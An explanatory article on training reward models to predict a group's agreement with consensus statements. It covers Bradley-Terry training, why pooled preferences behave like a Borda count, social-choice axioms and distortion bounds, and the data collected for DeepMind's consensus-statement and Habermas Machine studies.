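# Training reward models to predict group agreement rather than individual preference

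## Reward models, consensus statements and group agreement

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to give a piece of text a numerical score. Developers of language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, use reward models to steer what those systems write. People compare sample answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then favour answers with high scores. The score usually represents how good the people comparing the answers would judge an answer to be. A reward model for consensus statements scores only texts that might be proposed to a particular group as its common position, and the score should track how widely the group's members would endorse them.

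In most systems of this kind, a reward model predicts how far each member would agree with a statement, and a separate formula or voting method, rather than a neural network, combines the predictions. Other methods learn a group-level signal directly from patterns of ratings, without predicting each member's agreement.

Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, developed the approach. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to draft statements for small groups of British participants and a reward model to choose among the drafts. Much of the same team then built the Habermas Machine, a mediation system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published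 in *Science*, presented the system along with experiments on 5,734 people.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training starts with an annotator who sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence answers to why the sky is blue. One explains that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other refers vaguely to light and physics. The annotator picks the first, and the training example records that choice without a reason.

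To learn from such choices the network needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Give every item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of the two strengths:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Neural networks naturally output numbers of either sign, so one writes each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p = exp(r), and the formula becomes

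P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: add 100 to every score and no prediction changes, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Lambert calls the whole formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

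The network is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation at the end of the text into a single number. Both texts of a pair go through the same network. Training then adjusts the network to bring down the loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen text two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training therefore adjusts the network strongly after confident mistakes and very little after pairs it already predicts well.

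Many studies ask annotators to rate texts on a Likert scale rather than compare them side by side. A Likert scale is an ordered scale that might run from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". Ratings convert easily into comparisons, since someone who gives one text a 6 and another a 3 has in effect preferred the first. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separately.

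Converting ratings into preference pairs discards information about whether a person agrees with either statement. Someone who rates two statements 7 and 5 yields the same training pair as someone who rates them 3 and 1, though the first person agrees with both statements and the second with neither. Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model on such pairs, so its "agreement score" predicts which statements a person would agree with more than others, and is only a proxy for whether the person would agree with any of them.

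The simplest way to use a working reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the generator produces N candidate texts and the developers keep the one that scores highest. This leaves the generator unchanged. For a lasting change, developers can train the generator further on the high-scoring texts, a method called rejection sampling, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator towards higher scores and penalises it for drifting far from the original model. Both DeepMind systems use best-of-N selection. Bakker and colleagues sampled 16 candidates at a time, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example for the Habermas Machine.

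### What a consensus statement is

Bakker and colleagues use "consensus" in its common sense, to mean agreement among a large fraction of a group about a topic or course of action, without requiring unanimity. A consensus statement puts that agreement into words. A draft is a candidate statement until the group accepts it.

One of their examples concerns the question whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Three participants wrote opinions:

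- The higher limits are fine, in one participant's view, but some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, should come down, with better enforcement to reduce accidents.
- Another participant wanted lower limits, because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel, wears tyres into microscopic particles and kills people, all without shortening the average journey by much.
- The remaining participant found the limits mostly fine and liked the reduced ones around local schools and parks.

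The system used these to produce a candidate statement, written in the first person plural. It stated that current speed limits are appropriate, that the authorities should enforce them more strictly where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

The consensus statement looks like a reasonable but slightly lopsided compromise. The participant who wanted lower limits does not get them. The statement keeps only that participant's reasons, and uses them to support a proposal for public education that none of the three participants had made. The participant who wanted to go below 30 mph in towns gets the enforcement but not the reduction. Even a careful outside reader cannot tell from the wording whether these two people would sign the statement.

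Unlike a summary, a consensus statement may leave out a disagreement or use wording that avoids it, as long as the people concerned endorse the result. A reader can check a summary against its sources, and a fair summary of the three opinions would have to report that the participants disagreed about lowering limits. Bakker and colleagues draw this distinction in criticising earlier work on summarising opinions, which relied on third parties to judge the output and never consulted the people who held the opinions. In their own experiments, the same participants wrote the opinions and rated the candidate statements, once for agreement and once for the quality of the writing and argument.

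### Three targets for the score

A reward model could predict at least three different things about the speed-limit statement, and the word "preference" covers all of them.

A reward model could predict what a typical rater prefers, as ordinary reward models do. Its training data pool the comparisons of many annotators, and the network receives the prompt and the text but no information about who is judging. It would therefore give the speed-limit statement the same score whichever three people had written the opinions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had aligned their model to "a set of labelers' preferences". Those preferences were shaped partly by the instructions, by the fact that the labelers were paid, and by the researchers who answered questions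 about edge cases. The researchers did not claim that these were the right people to ask. They suggested that one path forward was to train models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

To predict what one particular person endorses, the network needs some information about that person. An opinion-conditioned reward model takes the question, the person's written opinion and the candidate statement as inputs. Tessler and colleagues call theirs a personalized reward model. The speed-limit statement now has three scores instead of one, and the score for the participant who wanted lower limits is presumably the lowest.

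What a group endorses depends on who is in it. If two more people who also want lower limits join the group of three, the statement that present limits are appropriate may go from a plausible common position to a minority view, even though neither its wording nor anyone's opinion has changed.

A group's endorsement also has to be expressed as a number, which can be calculated in more than one way. If five members rate a statement 7, 7, 7, 3 and 3 on the seven-point scale, the mean is 5.4, which looks like solid approval. The minimum is 3, because the least satisfied members somewhat disagree. The share who agree, counting ratings of 5 and above, is 60%. The table below compares this statement, labelled A, with two other invented statements.

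| Statement | Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 3, 3 | 5.4 | 3 | 60% |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 40% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 80% |

Statement A has the highest mean rating, B the highest minimum, and C the largest share of people agreeing. A delights a majority but annoys two people. Nobody objects to B, but hardly anybody wants it. C has the broadest support but one furious opponent. Choosing between these measures requires a judgement about what a group owes its dissenters, which more accurate predictions cannot settle. Bakker and colleagues reported both the mean and the minimum. They also checked the median, which suits ratings better in one respect, since the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. However, the median for A is 7, the same as it would be without its two opponents.

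"Group agreement" has a further meaning in this literature. Tessler and colleagues use it for an index of how united a group is about a policy position such as "Taxes are too high", calculated as the share who agree minus the share who disagree. An 80–20 split in favour gives 60 percentage points, and an even split gives zero. Bakker and colleagues used a related measure that treats a group wholly against a position as just as united as a group wholly in favour. For candidate statements they counted only agreement, because a statement that everyone rejected would otherwise score as well as one that everyone accepted.

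### Predicting the members or predicting the group

A group score is usually calculated from the members' individual scores. With five people and 16 candidate statements, the opinion-conditioned reward model runs 80 times, once for each pairing of a person's opinion with a statement. An aggregation rule, such as taking the mean, then combines the five scores for each statement into one, and the system returns the statement with the highest result. The Habermas Machine instead converts each person's scores into a ranking and runs a simulated election among the statements.

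Predicting individual ratings and then aggregating them has practical advantages. When five people rate a statement, they provide five examples of how an opinion relates to a rating but only one example of how a group responds. A model of individuals can also be applied to a combination of people who have never met, provided each of them writes down an opinion. And because the aggregation rule is separate from the network, whoever runs the system can change the rule without retraining. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues value this last property because the rule is a visible way to control how much weight different perspectives get.

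Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. This doesn't matter when a model ranks texts for one person, but it makes scores for different people hard to compare. Bakker and colleagues simply assumed that the scores were comparable.

A more basic worry is that a written opinion may reveal too little. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote 65 words on average, and the model had to use those words to predict their reactions to statements they had not yet seen. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes a small test of the same idea without a trained reward model. In the test data, 42 people had written their opinions on abortion and rated five other statements from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the probability a chat model assigned to each statement given a participant's opinion, then compared the ranking by probability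 with the ranking by rating. The correlation was somewhat low even with the full opinion, but it tended to rise as the model received more of the text. This suggests that prediction is difficult partly because people write so little, though the test covered only one topic and 42 people, and a network trained for the task may get more out of the same words.

The alternative is to learn agreement at the group level. Pol.is and Remesh, two online platforms for large consultations, take a similar approach. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and software groups people who share opinions and identifies points of consensus and division. Tessler and colleagues object that such tools work mainly from the votes and so make limited use of what the contributions mean. A reward model can partly address this limitation if its developers train it to predict a group-level score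 from a statement's wording. One candidate is a bridging score, which is high only when an item gets good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other.

Such a model doesn't require anyone to write an opinion, which makes it attractive for very large populations. But if the text is its only input, it has learned how the people who supplied the ratings were divided, and it will give the speed-limit statement the same score for any group of five people.

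## Why a reward model trained on pooled preferences misses group agreement

A group of five rates two candidate statements, A and B, on the seven-point scale. Three members give A a 7 and B a 6. The other two give A a 1 and B a 5.

| Statement | Three members | Two members | Mean | Minimum | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 60% |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 100% |

B scores higher than A on every measure of group agreement. Nobody rejects B, while three members strongly support A and two firmly oppose it. But a pooled reward model learns from one comparison per member, and three of the five comparisons favor A.

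Write d for A's lead, r(A) − r(B). The Bradley–Terry loss over the five comparisons is

−3 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d)

and it reaches its lowest point where σ(d) = 3/5, so that the predicted probability equals the share of comparisons A actually won. Solving for d gives ln(3/2), or about 0.41. The reward model puts A ahead, and best-of-N selection returns A. More data would not help, since five thousand people divided in the same proportions would also give 0.41.

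The score predicts comparisons perfectly well. It fails as a measure of group agreement because pooled comparisons leave out information that the measure needs. Strength of preference goes first: A's supporters prefer it by one point and its opponents prefer B by four, but each person's comparison counts once. (A developer who discarded near-tied ratings would drop the three 7–6 comparisons and get the opposite result.)

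The line between acceptable and unacceptable goes too, as it does whenever ratings become pairs.

Finally, pooled totals don't show who disagreed. Suppose the group splits 3–2 on each of ten such pairs. The same two people could be in the minority every time, or each of the five could be in the minority four times. Most people would consider the group badly divided in the first case and fairly healthy in the second, yet the pooled totals are identical.

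An opinion-conditioned reward model recovers some information about who disagreed, because each training pair comes with the opinion of the person who ranked it. But a model trained on pairs still has no direct information about how strongly each person preferred one option or whether they found either acceptable.

### Pooled training as a Borda count

With only two statements, the pooled model follows the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more, Bradley–Terry training with "hidden context" ranks them by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity in pooled data.

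In a Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the highest total wins. The equivalent for comparison data is a text's average win rate. If P(a over c) is the share of people who prefer text a to text c, the Borda count of a is, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

Σ P(a over c), summed over every other text c

The derivation extends the calculation for A and B. With several texts, one score per text usually can't reproduce every pairwise win rate. At the lowest loss, though, the totals must match. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

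Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every other text once, and the right side is the average number it actually gets. If r(a) is no higher than r(b), then a's predicted chance of beating any third text is no better than b's, and its predicted chance of beating b is at most one half. So a's predicted total can't exceed b's, and because predicted and actual totals match, a's actual total can't exceed b's either. A text with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. The same argument, starting from a strictly higher score, gives the converse. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a penalty on large scores, which ensures that a minimum exists and leaves the ordering unchanged.

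The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite set of texts, and a model free to give each text any score.

Borda counts can favour compromise. Suppose everyone in the group of five rates a third statement, C, a 3. A beats both B and C by 3–2, which gives it 1.2 expected wins. B loses to A but beats C 5–0, for a total of 1.4. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model now puts B ahead of A by about 0.3. Although C is nobody's first choice, including it gives some information about the strength of preferences, because A's opponents rank C between B and A, while A's supporters rank nothing between them.

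Pooling doesn't always rank the majority's favourite first. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, while 90% value option B at 3 and the rest value it at 1. A's mean is 6 and B's is 2.8, but B ranks above A because the set also includes option C, which everyone values at 2. An egalitarian might welcome that result and a utilitarian would not, but it wasn't a deliberate choice between those views. A ranking of A and B that depends on whether someone also wrote C is an unreliable guide to how widely a group would endorse either.

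Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no training method can recover the mean rating from the same comparisons. Their counterexample, adapted to the seven-point scale, starts with a statement X that everyone rates 4. In one case, half the people rate another statement, Y, a 7 and half rate it a 3, so Y's mean is 5. In the other case, half rate Y a 5 and half rate it a 1, so its mean is 3. Exactly half the comparisons favour Y in both cases, so no amount of such data can show whether Y's mean is higher or lower than X's.

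Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical ratings recovers the mean even with hidden context. Projects that collect seven-point ratings and convert them into pairs therefore discard information they could have used to estimate the mean. However, regression on pooled ratings would recover the mean for everyone who supplied data, which may be far from the mean for a particular group of five people.

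The same limitation applies to the Borda theorem. It describes fitted scores for a fixed set of texts, but a reward model for consensus statements must score new texts from their wording. A network trained on pooled preferences can at best approximate the win rate a new statement would have among people like its annotators. The theorem guarantees nothing about a group of five who differ from those annotators.

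Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They mixed comparisons of chatbot answers based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They then tested the trained models on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness comparisons did so in 52.4%, and the one trained on the mixed data did so in 25.1%.

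They also trained networks to output a distribution of scores for each text instead of a single number. Choosing texts by the low end of that distribution cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Applied to consensus statements, the method might give A a wide spread and B a narrow one. That would be a useful warning that A is divisive, but it would not identify which group members are likely to object.

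### Which voting axioms fail, and whether they matter

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, tests voting rules against axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone ranks one text above another, the combined ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of texts, the rule returns that ranking.

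Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training can violate both axioms when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, even if every voter supplies a complete ranking. The failure of Pareto optimality is surprising because every standard voting method satisfies it in ordinary elections.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs just one voter and a limit on the size of the weights. To put numbers to it, suppose the voter gives a text's first feature a weight of 0.1 and its second a weight of 1. Three texts have the following features:

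| Text | First feature | Second feature | Voter's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The only voter prefers c to b. But a differs from the other two by about a whole unit on the first feature, while b and c are nearly identical. When the total weight is limited, training lowers the loss most by putting nearly all of it on the first feature. Text c then scores about −0.01, below b. With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary, because large score differences add heavily to the loss on comparisons where voters disagree, which keeps the weights small.

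A modern reward model is much more flexible than a weighted sum, because training also changes the features. If scores could take any value, the Borda result would apply and Pareto optimality would hold, because a text that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every third text and wins every direct comparison between the two. Hollender and Kraiczy show that moderate flexibility doesn't guarantee this. A model can still score the unanimously preferred text lower if its scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or if it is a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Neither paper establishes how often a large trained language model would override a unanimous preference.

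Pairwise majority consistency fails even with unrestricted scores, and statements A, B and C are an example. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the axiom requires A to come first, but the Borda count puts B first. For a consensus statement, this violation is an improvement, because the axiom expresses majority rule, which would select A even though two of five people rated it 1.

Pareto optimality matters more. If every member of a group rates B above A, B has the higher mean and the higher minimum, and no sensible measure of group agreement would rank A higher. But the voters in these theorems are all the people who supplied training data, and thousands of people are almost never unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, and they prefer to treat a few written principles as the voters. If all five members of a small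 group prefer B but most annotators preferred A, a pooled model can rank A higher without violating any axiom on its training data.

Changing how preferences are aggregated does not remove this danger. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that ranks each text by how many others it beats in a majority vote, subject to Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem, whose solutions satisfy both axioms. Each method still combines the voters' preferences into one ranking, which is wrong for a group that differs from those voters.

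### How much average agreement can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing the highest average utility any available option could give a population by the average utility of the option the method selects. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always selects the option with the highest average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half of that utility.

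Gölz and colleagues model each person as assigning every text a utility between 0 and 1, and choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how consistently people follow their utilities. They suggest a β of about 4.6, at which someone comparing a perfect text with a worthless one picks the worthless one 1% of the time.

If each person makes just one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

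(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. At β = 4.6 this is about 2.34. An alternative to reward modelling called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of texts that no other mix beats on average, achieves that figure. The Borda count, and with it pooled Bradley–Terry training, does strictly worse, though its distortion can't exceed the square of the same expression, about 5.5. In the worst case, then, the selected text gives less than 43% of the best available average, but never less than about 18%.

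These bounds apply only to mean utility, not to the minimum or the share of people who agree. In the population behind the 2.34, a small minority gives one text a utility of 1 and every other text 0. The majority gives that text 0 and all the others a small positive utility. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two blocs so that every comparison comes out even, which makes it impossible to identify the minority's favourite from the comparisons. That text has the highest mean utility, but it would be a terrible consensus statement because most people get nothing from it.

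The assumption about inconsistent choices can also change which option pooled training ranks first. People with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the data reflects how strong their preferences are. If the seven-point scale is mapped evenly onto utilities from 0 to 1 and β = 4.6, the three people who prefer A to B by one point would choose A only 68% of the time, and the two who prefer B by four points would choose A about 4% of the time. A then wins about 43% of comparisons, and pooled training correctly puts B first.

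Converting ratings into pairs largely removes that signal, since a 7 always beats a 6. Gölz and colleagues point out that the Borda count has infinite distortion in the classic setting, where people's choices never vary. Real ratings presumably lie in between, because a person who rates the same statement twice won't always give the same number. Either way, the ceiling of 5.5 is not guaranteed for pairs derived from ratings.

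A reward model trained on pooled preferences can also favor a text that few people like when the system selects from a limited batch of candidates. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which most people love text c, slightly like text a and get nothing from text b, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b scores higher than a. This is harmless if the system can return c, but if the generator rarely writes anything like c, the system picks b, and the loss grows exponentially with β.

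Their theorem covers training that must keep the generator close to its original behaviour, not best-of-N selection. But a batch of 16 drafts may also contain nothing like the texts that dominated the training comparisons, and the same misordering could then determine which draft is selected.

Gölz and colleagues also note that a method can in principle avoid their lower bound when each person makes several comparisons, by using the links between that person's answers. Pooling discards these links, but developers of consensus systems usually have them, since each participant rates several statements.

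### When people accept more than one answer

A forced choice also hides how many options a person could accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to questions on contested local topics such as religion, language and ethnic relations. They drew the topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models each write one answer per prompt. For each prompt, three randomly assigned participants judged separately whether each answer was acceptable and gave a short reason. After filtering, the data covered 107 prompts, or 321 cases of one person judging a set of three answers.

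On 225 of those occasions, or 70%, the participant accepted more than one answer. Participants accepted all three answers in 85 cases and none in six. For 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. A system that keeps a single winner per prompt would discard the other accepted answers. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three raters accepted an answer that took a pragmatic corporate view, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace practice.

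The counts alone don't justify a term as strong as "hidden consensus", which Chua and colleagues use for the discarded majority-backed answers. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each judgement had been independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, we would expect participants to accept more than one answer on about 230 occasions, and about 86 prompts to have at least two majority-backed answers. This is almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. The totals therefore show that these people accepted answers readily when the format allowed it, but not that support was concentrated on particular answers. The participants' written reasons do suggest that many acceptances were considered.

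The sample is also small. The 321 occasions come from only 20 people, and some age bands contain a single person, so the 70% can't be taken as an estimate for Malaysia or for people in general. But the tendency was not confined to a few individuals, since all 20 accepted more than one answer per prompt on average, with individual averages from 1.33 to 2.69.

A point about measurement carries over from Chua and colleagues' work, although they didn't train a reward model and accepting a chatbot's answer commits a person to less than endorsing a statement made in their name. A forced choice can't show whether everyone finds a statement acceptable. Statement B could be acceptable to all five members and still lose every comparison made by A's supporters. Asking members about the acceptability of each statement separately would reveal that.

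### Judgements from outside the group

Even a perfect method for combining judgements can't measure a group's agreement if the judgements come from people outside the group. Bakker and colleagues criticise earlier research in which third parties judged whether a summary made sense in light of the opinions. Those third parties could check the summary's content, but they couldn't report whether the people who held the opinions would endorse it.

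A reward model can have either this limit or the pooling problem without the other. If developers gave the network each member's opinion but had outsiders guess how that member would rate a statement, the model would learn to predict the outsiders' guesses. If they instead collected ratings from the people concerned and pooled them, the model would make the error in the example of A and B. To predict a group's agreement, developers need ratings from people judging on their own behalf and a way to tell the network whose judgement it is predicting.

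Outside judges may often guess participants' answers correctly, particularly when the opinions are blunt. But someone has to check those guesses against the actual answers, and anyone who has the actual answers can train on them directly.

### When pooling is good enough

Pooling preferences makes a reward model easier to train and run. Annotators don't need to write opinions or identify themselves, any existing set of comparisons can be used, and the trained model scores a text once instead of once per group member. Pooling also averages out the effects of carelessness and mood, which matters when each person contributes only a few noisy judgements.

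Pooling preferences is adequate where raters share a standard and differ mainly by mistake. Ge and colleagues accept the usual statistical approach for people who are making noisy estimates of a common truth. Bakker and colleagues call the assumption of shared preferences reasonable for summarising an article, because the facts in the article provide a standard. Their own system pools quality ratings, using participants' averages to decide which statements the generator should learn from, but it keeps each person's agreement ratings together with that person's opinion.

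Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks texts by their mean utility if individual people's deviations from those means are independent across texts and follow the same distribution, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Ordinary rating errors might plausibly meet these conditions.

Statements A and B don't meet this condition. Ratings of A deviate from its mean by +2.4 or −3.6, and ratings of B by +0.4 or −0.6, a spread one sixth as large. The deviations also aren't independent, because the same two people gave the below-average ratings of both statements. Ratings normally vary less for a statement that unites a group than for one that divides it, so the condition tends to fail for the comparisons that a search for consensus depends on.

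## The training data: written opinions, candidate statements and ratings from the same people

An opinion-conditioned reward model learns from people who write their opinion on a question and then rate statements on the same question. Preference datasets rarely contain both opinions and ratings, so Bakker and colleagues collected their own data. Their study, including both training and testing, involved 3,211 people in 746 groups and cost about £46,000.

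### Choosing the questions

The researchers wrote 152 seed questions by hand, mostly of the form "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?". They gave ten random seed questions at a time to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, which wrote another in the same style. They repeated this until they had 3,500 new questions, then read every one and kept 2,922.

Some of the 578 rejected questions made no sense, depended on jargon or assumed something false. Others were too narrow or too broad for people to disagree about reasonably. Bakker and colleagues also removed questions they thought likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, particularly about protected characteristics such as race, religion, sex and disability. This was sensible, but it left the reward model with little direct training on some of the disagreements where common ground is probably hardest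 to find.

The researchers sorted the questions by topic and held out 14 whole topics, containing 302 questions, for testing. Another 300 test questions came from topics that training did cover, which left 2,320 questions for training. Holding out whole topics makes the test harder because questions within a topic overlap so much. One topic contained 25 questions about food taxes, including whether to tax junk food and whether to remove all tax on food and groceries. Training a reward model on answers to one of these questions makes the other an easier test.

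### One round of data collection

Participants joined through a crowdsourcing platform, took a short comprehension test and waited in an online lobby until a group of four or five could form. Each session lasted 45 minutes to an hour and covered four questions, one per round.

Each participant first wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words in five minutes or less. The researchers disabled pasting and asked people not to consult outside sources. This opinion is the only information the reward model later receives about the person. People wrote before they saw any candidate statements, which helps because someone who had just read six polished statements might have borrowed their phrases. The model would then have learned from clues that it wouldn't have when scoring statements for a new group.

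A language model wrote the candidates from the opinions while participants waited for up to two minutes. In the full procedure, everyone then rated six candidates. For a group of five, two candidates drew on all five opinions, two on four of them and two on three, and participants did not know that some opinions had been left out. For each of these three sets of opinions, the system drafted 16 texts and the reward model selected two, the best under each of two aggregation rules. The first iteration had no reward model, so the language model wrote only two candidates per set.

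Bakker and colleagues omitted opinions in order to get data on statements built from three, four and five opinions. But the omissions also had people rating statements that took no account of what they had written. If every candidate had drawn on every opinion, most of the training statements would have made at least some concession to the person rating them, and the reward model would have had few examples of a statement that passes over someone's view. (People whose opinions the system left out did dissent more often, as a later test found.)

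Participants saw the question, their own opinion and a candidate statement on one screen, and rated their agreement with the candidate and its quality on separate seven-point scales. A model trained on a single overall rating couldn't have distinguished a badly written statement of a participant's own view from a well-written statement of the opposite view. Bakker and colleagues trained the reward model on the agreement ratings and the generator on the 3,880 candidates whose quality ratings averaged above 5. They ignored agreement when training the generator so that it would keep producing a range of stances for the reward model to choose among.

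Showing people their own opinion probably made their ratings more consistent with it. That helps the model learn, but it may also make people look more predictable than if they had read the statement a week later without the reminder.

Participants also rated the bare proposal behind each question, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", which showed how divided a group was to begin with. Although the researchers had picked questions that people could reasonably disagree about, many groups had little disagreement to resolve. In the test sessions, 50.6% of group discussions on familiar topics had at least one dissenter, compared with only 37.1% on held-out topics.

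### Who counts as a reliable rater

Participants rated every candidate, then rated them all again in a new random order. With six candidates and two scales, this came to 24 answers per question, so some people were bound to start clicking at random.

To find them, Bakker and colleagues compared each person's first and second ratings using Cohen's kappa with linear weights, which means that a two-point change counts twice as much as a one-point change:

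κ = 1 − (average gap between first and second ratings) / (average gap expected by chance)

The gap expected by chance is the average gap when the person's first ratings are paired with their second ratings at random. Perfect repetition gives a kappa of 1, and random clicking gives about 0. The researchers set the threshold at 0.6, and 1,028 of the 1,524 training participants (67%) passed. In early batches, the scores formed two clusters with 0.6 roughly between them, which supports the idea that most people in the lower cluster were not paying attention.

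However, kappa also depends on how much of the scale a person uses. For example, two invented participants might each rate 24 candidates twice. The first gives two 5s on each pass, to different candidates each time, and 6s to the rest. Only four ratings change, each by one point, yet kappa is about −0.09. The second spreads ratings evenly from 1 to 7, changes half of them by one point, and gets about 0.78. The threshold would exclude the first participant and keep the second. A model of group agreement should learn about people who find most statements acceptable, and some of the 496 excluded participants may have been such people, though the pass rate doesn't show how many.

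### From six ratings to fifteen pairs

Six ratings yield 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs for one person on one question. Suppose a participant rates the six candidates 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2. The main text of the 2022 paper mentions only the removal of ties, which would remove one pair, the two 5s. The appendix gives a stricter rule, which drops every pair whose ratings differ by one point or less. This rule also removes the pair rated 7 and 6, both pairs rated 6 and 5, and the pair rated 3 and 2, leaving ten pairs.

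Bakker and colleagues also tried the looser rule, but the stricter one led to faster training and better predictions, even on test pairs that included one-point differences. Such differences are presumably often noise, since someone who rates the same statement twice can easily give scores one point apart.

The first round of collection produced 6,639 pairs and the second 3,795, for a total of 10,434. That is about ten pairs per reliable participant, although each participant's four questions could have yielded 60. Part of the gap arose because the number of candidates varied between sessions, some people ran out of time, and the researchers kept a fifth of the questions for validation. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people also often gave the candidates similar ratings.

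The pairs also contain less information than their number implies. A participant who misreads one statement can spoil five pairs at once. Bakker and colleagues found that the reward model began to overfit, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones, before it had completed one full pass through the data. They attribute this early overfitting to the many pairs that share candidates.

In the earlier example of statements A and B, this rule removes the three pairs rated 7 against 6, which turns a 3–2 majority for A into 2–0 for B. This is an inference from the rule; Bakker and colleagues do not report it. Because the filter treats weak preferences as no preference, it favours the better consensus statement here.

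But the comparison leaves out A's three supporters, so the reward model learns only how A's two opponents reacted. A participant who rates every candidate 5 or 6 contributes no pairs. The training data therefore lean towards people with strong reactions and include very little from anyone who would agree with almost any statement.

### The Habermas Machine data

Tessler and colleagues kept the core of this procedure but had each participant do more. Groups, typically of five, spent about an hour discussing three questions drawn from a pool of roughly 5,500. Participants wrote an opinion, rated a set of initial statements for endorsement and quality, and ranked them by how much they agreed with each. They then wrote a critique of the winning statement, rated and ranked a set of revised statements, and chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

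The rankings can show which of two statements a person prefers even when they would rate both 6, while the ratings show how acceptable the person finds each statement, which rankings alone don't. The critiques record what a person objects to in a particular draft, which an opinion written beforehand can't include.

The data are public, and an outside description, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, lists four files, which contain the comparisons between candidate statements, the final preference rankings, the ratings of the bare proposals, and the survey answers that participants gave after each round. Other researchers have begun to reuse the data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the generated group statements to measure ambiguity, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the opinions to compare ways of selecting a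 small representative set.

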